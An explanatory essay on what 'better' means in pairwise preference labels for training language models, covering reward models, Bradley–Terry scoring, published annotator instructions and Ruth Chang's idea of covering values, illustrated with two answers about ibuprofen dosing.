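# What "better" means when annotators compare language model responses

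## Pairwise preference labels, reward models and covering values

In pairwise preference annotation, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, then records which response is better. The annotator may be a paid rater, a volunteer, or a chatbot user who sees two answers side by side and clicks on one. Developers also use language models as annotators, called LLM judges. AI companies train language models on these labels, and public leaderboards such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) use them to rank models.

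The training method built on these labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), exists because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. People and AI models can also tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one, as Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

The simplest question to ask an annotator is "Which response is better?" Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook. One response is the single word "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer one. Someone filling in a crossword could just as sensibly prefer the shorter one, and no one could tell from the labels that the two people wanted different things.

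### Two answers about ibuprofen

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for back pain. This is an ordinary question with a reasonably definite answer. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the US text for packets sold without prescription, lists backache among the drug's uses. According to *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, from the NHS, Britain's health service, an adult can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart, with no more than six tablets (1,200 mg) in 24 hours. Nobody should take it for more than ten days without a doctor's advice, or combine it with related painkillers such as naproxen or aspirin.

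Response A is long, confident and well formatted, with headings and a table of doses. It explains how the drug reduces swelling, advises taking it with food, and suggests heat and gentle movement. Its one error is to give 3,200 mg as the most an adult can take in a day without seeing a doctor. PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' *IBUPROFEN Tablets, USP* (2025), a US prescription label, does give 3,200 mg as the daily maximum, but for patients whose dose a physician adjusts and monitors. For someone treating their own back pain, it is more than two and a half times the NHS figure.

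Response B is four sentences long. It gives the NHS dose and limits, tells the user to ask a pharmacist first if they have had a stomach ulcer or take other medicines, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain does not go away. Everything in it is correct, but it leaves out much of the true and useful information in A.

### From a choice to a score

When the annotator picks A, the interface may also let her say how strongly she prefers it. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favor one response. In that work, as in others, the developers reduced the answer to a binary signal before training on it. The reward model receives the prompt, one response marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected", but not her reason for choosing. The criterion she used is part of the "hidden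 context", the term for anything that affected a label without appearing in the data.

The label "chosen" is also purely relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and well-documented case, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers then took a language model, removed the final layer that it uses to pick words, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

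The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects those numbers to choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it as follows. Give each item a positive strength $p$, and let the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B be A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A neural network outputs numbers that can be negative, so write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

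$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.8 and response B a score of 0.8. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is $1/(1+\exp(-1))$, or about 73%. With a gap of zero the prediction would be 50%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. The same formula gives the gap from the annotators' choices. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick A, the gap that fits is $\ln(73/27)$, which is again about 1.

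Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices more probable. The usual penalty for one label is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the chosen response. Our annotator chose A, so the penalty is 0.31. Had she chosen B, it would have been 1.31, and the correction to the scores would have been larger too. Either way, training on the label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. Because the same network scores every response in the dataset, it also raises the scores of other texts that resemble the winner. If long answers with headings tend to win, those features will tend to raise the score, whether or not anyone meant to reward them.

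The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the shift can even differ from prompt to prompt, because adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If an answer about ibuprofen scores 1.8 and a poem scores 1.2, the scores therefore don't show that the ibuprofen answer is better, since the two respond to different prompts and no annotator compared them.

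The gap also reflects how reliably people choose one response, which is different from how much better that response is. A slight advantage that everybody notices, such as tidier formatting, can produce a bigger gap than a serious fault that most people miss. Most annotators could easily miss the wrong daily limit in response A, for example. The same 73% can come from annotators who share a criterion or from annotators who apply quite different ones.

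Ouyang and colleagues found that reward model scores carry over, with a small loss of accuracy, to contractors whose labels were not used in training. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This is good evidence that the scores capture something about what such people choose, but it is almost no evidence about their reasons.

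### From the score to the language model

In the last stage the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In symbols, training maximises

$$\text{average } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price, Rafailov and colleagues explain, the language model could wander into kinds of text where the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

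At this stage, the reward model scores responses in place of all the annotators, so a preference that someone expressed about painkillers can affect what the language model writes about hay fever or tax returns.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces $r$ with $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the starting model's, so the language model also serves as the reward model.

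Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Using an LLM judge does not remove the difficulty about criteria, because someone still has to write the question it answers, and that question can give as few criteria as one written for human annotators.

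### Better in what respect?

The annotator who chose response A has not necessarily made a mistake. Whether she has depends on what she was comparing.

| Respect | Which response is better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | B | A has the wrong daily limit |
| Safety for a reader who follows it | B | A permits a dangerous amount of self-treatment |
| Completeness | A | It covers food, heat, movement and how the drug works |
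| Brevity | B | Four sentences against a page |
| Clarity | Arguable | A's headings help a reader who skims, but B has less to skim |
| Confidence of tone | A | B hedges and refers the user elsewhere |

These verdicts are all compatible. Two people could agree on every row of the table and still give opposite labels if one was thinking about safety and the other about completeness.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a volume on whether values can be compared, Chang calls the respect in which two things are compared the "covering value". It is the V in "A is better than B with respect to V", and Chang argues that every comparison needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) notes that people often leave it out in everyday speech and rely on the context to supply it. A rater on the fortieth comparison of the day has much less context to go on than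 a worried patient with a packet in her hand, who can easily supply a covering value.

Most covering values have parts, which Chang calls contributory values. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality, clarity of thought and insight. If the covering value for the ibuprofen question is "being a good answer to a question about medicine", then accuracy, safety, completeness and clarity are plausible contributory values. A contributory value in one comparison can be the covering value in another, as accuracy is when annotators are asked "Which response is more accurate?"

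A response can be better in one respect without being better overall. Chang imagines a judge at a piano competition who must choose between two players, Anastice and Beatrice, on musical talent. The judge defends a vote for Anastice by pointing to her delightful phrasing. Phrasing is part of musical talent, but it cannot justify the prize if Beatrice is the more talented musician overall. Likewise, Response A's completeness counts in its favor, but it would not justify labeling A as better if B were the better medical answer overall.

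An attribute is a quality on which someone can judge responses separately, such as correctness, length or warmth. Only some attributes are contributory values. Length as such probably doesn't make an answer about ibuprofen better, but it may still influence which answer people choose. An overall preference is a single verdict between two responses, all things considered, and the weight of an attribute is how much a difference in it affects that verdict.

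Weights alone can reverse a label. Imagine two annotators who both give response A 6 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for completeness, and response B 10 for accuracy and 5 for completeness. One puts 70% of the weight on accuracy and 30% on completeness, and gets 6.9 for A and 8.5 for B. The other has the weights the opposite way round and gets 8.1 for A and 6.5 for B. (A weighted sum is only the simplest way to combine attributes. Plenty of people would treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying, however good the rest of the answer was.)

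### What a bare "better" leaves open

Asking for an overall judgment may still leave "better" unspecified. Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, examines judgments of this kind. A career in deep-sea diving is more exciting and one selling car insurance is more secure, yet a person may conclude that one of them is better, all things considered. Chang proposes that "all things considered" is a placeholder for a more comprehensive value, sometimes nameless, which has the things considered as parts and determines how they relate. If that is right, an instruction to judge "overall quality" tells the annotator that there is a covering value but leaves her to work out what is in it. "Unspecified better" therefore includes questions about overall quality that don't say what it includes, as well as questions with no stated respect at all.

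An instruction may not specify which values count. For example, it may leave open whether response A should get any credit for a confident tone, or whether it matters that the user might find B's caution irritating.

Each value can also be left undefined. Suppose Response A makes twenty factual claims, nineteen of them true. It is 95% accurate if annotators count errors, but a bad answer if they judge it by the harm its one error could do. Two annotators who both compare responses on accuracy can therefore disagree about which is better. "Helpful" is at least as ambiguous, since it might mean giving the user more information or leaving the user able to act safely.

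An instruction to annotators may not specify how to weight values. "Judge accuracy and completeness" specifies only which values count. "Put accuracy first, and use completeness only to break ties" also specifies their weights, but the annotator still has to decide whether accuracy depends on the number of errors or their seriousness.

A developer who finds too many labels favoring responses like A would want to know which of these gaps is responsible, because the remedies differ: a longer list of values, a better definition, or an explicit order of priority. The annotator may also have shared the developer's standard completely but not known that 3,200 mg was wrong. In that case, rewording the criterion would not have helped her, but a reference source might have. The label is the same in all of these cases, so the developer can't identify the cause from the label alone.

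These labels raise three questions. What criterion do annotators use to compare responses when they aren't given one, and do they all use the same one? Do their choices change when the question specifies a criterion? And when a reward model is trained on these choices, what does a higher score mean, beyond a greater chance that similar people would pick the response?

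## What annotators have been told to compare

The most direct evidence about annotators' criteria is the instructions they read before they start. Several research teams have published these, usually in an appendix, and they range from a request to judge "overall quality" to a page of definitions with a rule for resolving conflicts between them. The instructions show only what the researchers asked for, because annotators may misread them, forget them or lack the knowledge to apply them.

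### Questions that leave the criterion to the annotator

Some of the least detailed instructions are in prompts for LLM judges. *AIR* (2025), an analysis of how to build preference datasets, includes a prompt called Pair-Basic, in which the model acts as an expert evaluator and scores two responses to a conversation for "overall quality". The prompt doesn't define the term. In another version, Pair-Explained, the model points out the differences between the responses before scoring them. This makes the verdict easier to check, but a judge could note that response A on ibuprofen has a table of doses, that response B is shorter and that their daily limits differ, and still have no guidance on which difference matters most.

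People sometimes get similar freedom. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, told annotators that they should ultimately decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". Visitors to Arena vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so they at least know what they wanted from the answer.

"Overall quality" and "your own preference" both leave the criteria open, but only the first suggests that one response really is better and that an annotator could get it wrong. Two annotators asked for their own preference can give opposite labels and both be right, so a reward model trained on their labels is at best a model of what those people like. *AlpacaFarm* also compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's during the project. This could catch careless work, but an annotator can disagree with GPT-4 and still report their own preference correctly.

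The team asked annotators to choose "slightly better" when two responses barely differed, for instance only in punctuation. About 18% of the labels were "slightly better", and the team treated them like all the others in training.

To build Chinese preference data, *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) had 29 professional annotators first score each response against written criteria. When two responses had the same score, the annotators compared them on "overall user preference without detailed scoring criteria". They then combined the results into a ranking and checked it against the original scores.

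This is a sensible use of an open question, since annotators have already done most of the sorting with the written criteria. But a single ranking can then mix two kinds of judgment. If the ranking is A, C, B, an annotator might have put A above C because of the written criteria, and C above B because of a general impression of what users like. Once the ranking is converted into pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected", there is no way to tell which kind of judgment each pair reflects.

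### Lists of values in a rough order

OpenAI's early work on summarization gave annotators much more to go on. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and listed six things to consider:

- essence (does the summary represent the post well?)
- clarity
- accuracy
- purpose (does it serve the same purpose as the post?)
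- concision
- style (does it match the style of the post?)

The researchers told annotators that items nearer the top of the list generally carried more weight, but also that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". The annotators therefore knew the order of the weights but not their size, which can decide the label. Suppose clarity carries more weight than accuracy, as in the list, and one summary is a point better on clarity while the other is two points better on accuracy. If the weights are 80% for clarity and 20% for accuracy, the clearer summary wins by 0.4 points. If they are 60% and 40%, the more accurate one wins by 0.2.

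Annotators were supposed to learn the rest through practice. During paid training they labeled a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls. The researchers kept measuring how often each annotator agreed with them and fired the lowest performers. They trained and monitored annotators this closely because, in an earlier project, annotators had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

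On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed among themselves. That is weak evidence of a shared standard, because people who discuss a pair may agree on which response is better without agreeing on a criterion they would apply to the next pair. The 73% is more informative, because the researchers had written the instructions and still disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs.

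The priorities also changed with the material. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences read and to whether the summary matched the article's intent. Although the project described its criteria in detail, annotators giving a separate score for overall quality could consider accuracy, coverage and coherence "as well as others you feel are important".

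*Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual language model, lists four rules in a stricter order. It takes their wording, with small changes, from *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) and uses them to evaluate finished models rather than to label training data. The first rule is task fulfillment: "Does the completion answer the request accurately?" If both responses pass, annotators compare grammar next. The third rule is that the text should make sense, and the fourth lets personal preference play a part once the other criteria are met.

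A strict order removes the need for weights, because the annotator moves to the second rule only when the first doesn't separate the responses. But it requires the annotator to decide when a response has passed a rule, and Response A, with its one error, might pass or fail the first. The position of the third rule is also unclear, since annotators are told only that sense "should be considered". The introduction's question of which response follows the guidelines "to the highest extent" seems to call for adding up merits rather than applying the rules in order.

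Small changes in wording can matter too. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* told annotators to "feel free" to mark both responses as good. The *Aya Model* version of the instructions asked them to use ties sparingly, which presumably turned some near-ties into wins.

*Aya Model* also used GPT-4 as a judge, with a prompt based on the human guidelines but not identical to them. The prompt listed four rules with no stated priority. The first was about whether the answer was in the right language, and none mentioned creativity or personal preference. On samples of 100 prompts that a second person also rated, people agreed with each other 67.4% of the time and with GPT-4 about 61% of the time. The different rules may explain some of that gap. *Aya Model* itself attributes the low agreement on close comparisons to ties, which people recorded more often than GPT-4 did.

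### InstructGPT's rule for conflicts

Annotators for InstructGPT had to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published define each word and give examples. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task, which includes writing clearly and not rambling. A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless response doesn't harm people, property, the environment or important institutions, and bad real-world advice counts as harm. The instructions also cover conflicts between these values.

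The rule for trade-offs has several parts:

1. In most cases, rate the more truthful and harmless response above the more helpful one.
2. Make an exception if one response is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. All three conditions must hold.
3. If two responses are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user. If the task doesn't make this clear, mark a tie.
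4. In borderline cases, ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who is trying to help with the task.

Under this rule, an annotator who knows that Response A's daily limit for ibuprofen is wrong should fairly clearly choose Response B. The limit is both false and bad advice, and because the question is medical, the exception can't apply, however useful the rest of A may be. If the question had been about getting wine out of a carpet, a small error in a much fuller answer might have been acceptable.

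Annotators still have to decide some things for themselves. The rule doesn't define how much more helpful counts as "much", or how small an error has to be to count as slight. The customer-assistant test also requires annotators to imagine being the customer. Someone who wants a confident answer and someone who wants a cautious one could both apply that test honestly and disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the trade-offs were hard and told annotators to use their best judgment.

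The published rule comes from the instructions for the final evaluations. When annotators labeled the data that trained the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues had them prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting safety first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, and they left that for later work. They reversed the order for the evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about".

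If the InstructGPT reward score tracks any order of priority, it is therefore the one that puts helpfulness first, not the one in the published rule. An annotator following that order could reasonably choose response A because it covers more, but could also argue that an answer with a dangerous limit doesn't help anyone.

The largest InstructGPT model was trained with helpfulness first, but it also did well in the final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness came first and annotators preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time. That is encouraging, but annotators would reach different verdicts under the two orders only when the values conflict, and a model can behave poorly in those cases and still have a high overall win rate. The instructions also changed during the project as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure, so even the training labels may not all be based on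 the same criteria.

### Whose preference the question asks for

Instructions can name, define and rank values without making clear whose judgment the annotator should give. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) found this confusion throughout the research literature in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review published at the language-processing conference EMNLP. It covers 95 articles, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. "Preferences" meant usefulness for some purpose in some articles, taste in style in others, and principles of behavior in others. Many authors wanted "high-quality" output but said little about whether people agree on what that is. It was often unclear which features were supposed to make a summary better for everyone and which depended on the reader.

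In their review, Kirk and colleagues describe two approaches to writing guidelines. In the prescriptive approach, researchers try to make every comparison as unambiguous as possible. In the subjective approach, they let annotators interpret the criteria themselves, as Anthropic did with "helpful" and "harmless". Either can be reasonable, and Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to state which one they have chosen. Disagreement between annotators suggests that somebody has made a mistake if the guidelines are prescriptive, but it may accurately reflect different tastes if they are subjective. Several of the prescriptive projects in the review still had low agreement, so detailed guidelines are not enough to make annotators agree.

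Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, instead distinguishes three possible reasons for a developer to care what annotators say, each suited to a different question. Annotators might be extending the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for. They might be providing evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they might have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extending the developer's judgment and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for providing evidence. If annotators have authority, a developer could ask them whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all.

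Coyne argues that many, perhaps most, published instructions are unclear by this standard. His example is the InstructGPT instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Annotators might apply company policy, their own ideas of harm or the standards of their community, and the dataset would mix all three. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement between annotators is often low.

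The InstructGPT annotators didn't report any such confusion. In an anonymous survey, all 19 who responded agreed that the instructions made it clear what to do, and 58% agreed strongly. They also had clues from outside the instructions. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreement with its researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and the researchers answered their questions in a chat room. Partly for these reasons, Coyne counts InstructGPT as a case of extending the developer's judgment.

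But annotators can all find an instruction clear and still understand it differently, so the survey is only weak evidence against Coyne. His explanation for low agreement is plausible, but he bases it on reading documents. Varying the wording and seeing whether agreement changes would test it directly. His recommendation to split annotation into separate dimensions, and to decide whose judgment should count for each, doesn't depend on that explanation.

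### Recent instructions and what developers publish

Some recent projects have annotators look at each response separately before choosing between them. Cohere's report on its model *Command A* (2025) describes one such evaluation procedure. Annotators score each response from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), can then label common types of failure, and finally say which response they prefer and whether it is slightly or much better. About 65 annotators contribute to a typical evaluation of 800 samples. Cohere found that counting the strength of preference didn't change how models ranked, but that the extra options made annotators more confident in their ratings.

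Looking for failures first probably makes an annotator more likely to notice an error like the one in response A, but she still has to decide how much the error should count against A's merits. The procedure resembles the one in *CHEEMS*, except that Cohere's annotators state a preference for every pair, while Wen and colleagues use the open comparison only to break ties in score.

Other instructions specify what to ignore. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) ask each annotator to make 450 comparisons in spreadsheets, where headings and bold text appear as raw symbols, and not to let this formatting influence them. This is fair, since a response shouldn't be marked down for stray asterisks, but it also means that the labels carry no information about whether the headings would have helped a reader who saw them displayed properly. Wen and colleagues similarly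 told their LLM judge to disregard length.

The instructions given to annotators for the leading models of late 2026 are much harder to find. OpenAI's instructions for summaries date from 2020 and those for InstructGPT from 2022, and neither set reliably shows what OpenAI does now, let alone Anthropic or Google. Cohere's account is more recent, but it concerns the comparison of finished models. Open models don't provide the missing information either, since Lambert observes that none comes with fully open human preference data and collection methods.

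### How open "better" usually is

The table applies these instructions to the ibuprofen answers, on the assumption that the annotator knows A's daily limit is wrong.

| Instruction | What it specifies | What the annotator still has to decide | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIR*, Pair-Basic prompt | Overall quality | Which values count, and how much | A or B |
| *AlpacaFarm* | The annotator's own preference has the last word | How much each value matters to her | A or B |
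| Wen and colleagues, tied responses | Overall user preference, after scoring on criteria | What users would prefer | A or B, if the scores are equal |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Six values in rough order | The size of the weights | Does not apply (summaries only) |
| *Aya Model* | Four rules, with task fulfillment first | How serious an error breaks the first rule | B |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labels | Three values, with helpfulness first | Whether an answer with a dangerous limit can be helpful | A or B |
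| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with one exception | What counts as "much" or "slightly" | B |

Most of these research teams named at least some of the values they cared about, though some instructions, especially those for LLM judges, gave no criterion at all. The teams more often left out how much weight each value should get, or a definition precise enough to settle a close case.

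These few projects may not be typical. Teams that write careful guidelines have more reason to publish them than teams that simply ask annotators which response is better, so open questions of that kind are probably more common in practice than in published appendices.

The differences between instructions matter most when a developer combines datasets. Two datasets can both use the labels "chosen" and "rejected" even though one set of annotators was told to put accuracy first and the other to follow personal taste. Unless the developer records which instruction produced each label, the reward model learns from both datasets as if all the annotators had answered the same question.

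## Whether "better" means anything without a stated respect

Chang holds that every comparison needs a covering value, meaning a respect in which the things are compared. If she is right, "Which response is better?" is an incomplete question, though a developer who pools labels from several projects treats it as complete. Her example is the claim that philosophy is better than pushpin, an old children's game. Philosophy may be better for gaining understanding, and pushpin better for relaxing or for training hand-eye coordination. Without a stated respect, it is unclear what someone who accepts the claim has accepted.

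Under this argument, the bare annotation question can still be meaningful, because the context can supply the respect. The argument implies that an annotator who understood the question took a covering value from somewhere (the prompt, her training, her own taste), and that the meaning of her label depends on which value she took.

### Better without qualification

Some philosophers think a thing can be better without being better in any particular respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* separates several uses of "good". In one use, as in "It is good that you came", the word describes goodness *simpliciter*, or goodness without qualification. Traditional utilitarians appeal to this kind of goodness. A utilitarian could say that response B on ibuprofen is better than response A simply because the world goes better if the user reads B.

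Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, replies that such a person still has a covering value, such as the greatest happiness, even if it is the only value that matters in the end. She compares "better" with "greater". One rod can be greater than another only in some respect, such as length, mass or conductivity. The analogy won't persuade anyone who thinks that "better", unlike "greater", doesn't need a respect. But if "how well the world goes" can serve as a covering value, the requirement to have one is easy to meet, and the two sides are closer than they first appear.

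The dispute matters for annotation because a good response doesn't always lead to a good outcome. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Someone who also weighed the legal and moral considerations might well say that the model shouldn't do it. An annotator who tried to judge the effect on the world would have to think about far more than the two texts in front of her, so a developer who wants that judgment should probably ask for it explicitly.

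Asking which response the annotator *prefers* still requires a respect. Chang imagines someone who ranks skiing above hiking on pleasure, hiking above a trip to the Bahamas on cost, and the Bahamas trip above skiing on exoticism. These preferences form a circle, but they don't conflict, because each is in a different respect.

An annotator comparing three answers about ibuprofen could easily prefer A to B because A is more complete, B to C, a one-line response, because B is safer, and C to A because C is shorter. To match her choices, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Given one label for each pair, a Bradley–Terry model fits best by scoring all three the same and predicting 50% for every pair. Her choices are sensible, but the scores carry no information because the model treats all three as choices in a single respect.

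A preference is also different from a judgment about what is better. Chang distinguishes what someone most strongly prefers from what is best all things considered. An annotator might enjoy the answer with jokes but readily admit that the other is the better medical answer.

### What "overall" stands for

Developers often ask annotators for an overall judgment, which sounds like a respect in itself. Chang calls placeholders like "all things considered" schematic, and argues that they have no structure of their own. Philosophical talent has a structure, since originality contributes more to it than historical knowledge does. But it makes no sense to ask whether efficiency or kindness contributes more to "all things considered" until someone says what the phrase stands for. Efficiency counts for more if it stands for economic well-being, and kindness counts for more if it stands for moral goodness.

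"Overall quality" works the same way. Accuracy surely counts for more than warmth in an answer about ibuprofen, and probably for less in a message of condolence. The word "overall" doesn't specify these weights, so the annotator has to infer them from the request.

The value annotators use to compare responses may have no name. Chang notes that people recognized sexual harassment before they had the term, and described it with phrases like "behaving like a first-class jerk". Annotators could likewise share a fairly definite idea of a good answer to a medical question without being able to write it down. This is one reason to be careful about concluding that annotators had no common standard just because their instructions said only "better". But a developer can always claim that the labels track a value nobody has named yet, so some independent evidence that the value exists would help.

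### A test for a value that covers both

Chang offers such a sign, which she calls the nominal–notable test. A notable example of a value is an exceptionally fine one, and a nominal example is an exceptionally poor one. In a case from her later essay, someone can either save a drowning baby or keep an expensive pair of Italian shoes dry. The rescue is a notable example of moral value, and keeping the shoes dry is a nominal example of benefit to oneself. Most people will say that the rescue is better taking both values into account, not only that it is morally better and that dry shoes are better for their owner. On Chang's view, that judgment must rest on some value that includes both moral value and benefit to oneself, even if nobody has a name for it.

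The test uses pairs of responses. If an editor corrects response A's daily limit for ibuprofen and deletes its suggestion to try heat, the new version is much safer and very slightly less helpful. Almost anyone would call it better, and would mean more than "safer". A flat refusal to discuss medicines might be slightly safer than response B, because it gives no dose to misread, but it is useless, and B is plainly better. So either safety or helpfulness can outweigh the other, which suggests that some value covers both.

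Passing the test does not show that annotators use the same weights. The two annotators described earlier, who put 70% and 30% of the weight on accuracy and the rest on completeness, gave opposite labels to A and B. But they would both prefer a response that scores 10 for accuracy and 5 for completeness to one that scores 1 and 6. The first annotator's weighted scores are 8.5 and 2.5, and the second's are 6.5 and 4.5. Almost any reasonable weights produce agreement on pairs this lopsided, so passing the test shows only that people can weigh safety against helpfulness.

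There is also a philosophical doubt about the inference. Okapal (2010), in *Problematic Arguments for Comprehensive Values*, argues that Chang hasn't ruled out accounts on which a principle or an act of judgment settles the conflict without a further value. For example, people might judge the rescue better by applying a principle like "lives before property". If Okapal is right, the test doesn't establish a nameless value. Annotators would still need some way to trade safety against helpfulness, though, and it would still be an open question whether they share one.

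The test sometimes fails, as when Chang asks which of two birthday presents for a friend is intrinsically better, a handsome copy of *Pride and Prejudice* or a chiffon scarf. Even an extreme case doesn't help, because it makes no sense to say that *War and Peace* is better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms when only literary and sartorial merit count. She concludes that the giver has misunderstood the choice, which may depend on the friend's taste.

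If the prompt were "Write something" and the two responses were a sonnet and a working program that sorts a list, an annotator could not compare them until she knew whether the user was a poet or a student with programming homework. Most prompts contain much more information, so a complete failure to compare responses is probably rare.

### Three ways to read the question

When the instructions don't say in what respect a response should be better, the task might still set one respect for every annotator, the respect might vary with the annotator or the prompt, or nothing might determine a respect that ranks the two responses.

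The argument that the task fixes the standard for "better" starts with the noun that "better" modifies. People who call something a good knife are judging it as a knife, a use of "good" that philosophers, following Peter Geach, call attributive. "Better response" might likewise mean better *as a response to this request*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take roughly this view of RLHF. They argue that annotators typically judge "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a text follows instructions or how harmless it is, and that developers are wrong to describe these judgments as the annotators' own preferences.

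This explains why annotators don't judge responses by how many vowels they contain. But while the word "knife" gives a fair idea of what a knife is for, the purpose of a response depends almost entirely on the request, and the request may not make it clear. Someone who asks for the capital of France could be doing a crossword or planning a holiday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also base their argument on projects like InstructGPT, whose instructions named helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The argument is less convincing for a project like *AlpacaFarm*, which ultimately left the choice to the annotator's own preference.

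If the task does fix the value, most labels should stay the same when the question spells it out, for example by asking which answer is better "for an adult treating their own back pain." Annotators who disagreed should also agree more once they learn a relevant fact, such as the NHS limit. High agreement is weaker evidence of a shared value than it seems, because in many pairs one response is at least as good as the other on everything relevant and better on something. Chang excludes such cases from her account because a person can judge them correctly without weighing anything. To find out whether annotators share a value, a researcher needs pairs in which each response is better in some relevant way.

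If the value varies between annotators, each annotator's past labels should predict her next one better than other people's labels do. Naming a respect in the question should also make people agree more. Variation between prompts is a milder problem, because annotators could all agree that accuracy matters most in answers about painkillers and warmth matters most in condolences. A reward model would then have to learn how the weights depend on the prompt, but no two labels on the same pair would conflict.

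The value can change while someone is deciding. Chang describes a person choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach on wine glasses. The person wants to choose by pleasure but has no idea whether the concert will be pleasant, so they choose by novelty instead. Chang regards this as a common way to deal with missing information. An annotator who can't tell whether 3,200 mg is a safe daily limit might do the same and choose the response that is easier to read. Her label would then be a valid comparison of readability, but it would be recorded as a judgment about medicine.

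The remaining possibility is that the annotator clicks only because the interface requires it. If so, she might easily choose differently when she sees the pair again or when the two responses swap sides of the screen. But inattention or two nearly equal responses would have the same effects, so these changes alone can't show why she clicked. Evidence on whether annotators share criteria comes from repeated judgments and from several annotators labeling the same pair. A single dataset may well contain labels of all three kinds.

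### When neither response is better

Even a clear and shared value may not rank two responses. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and one response is funny while the other is moving. An annotator who knows what a good toast is reads both carefully and thinks neither is better. The two may not be equal either. If they were exactly equal, fixing a weak joke in the funny toast would make it better than the moving one, but she may reasonably feel that it doesn't and that she is as torn as before. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument.

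They disagree about what it shows. Some say that such items are incomparable, and others that "better" is vague. Chang holds that the items are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A minority think that one item is better but we can't tell which. On the first three views, an annotator who labels one toast better has recorded something that isn't determinately true.

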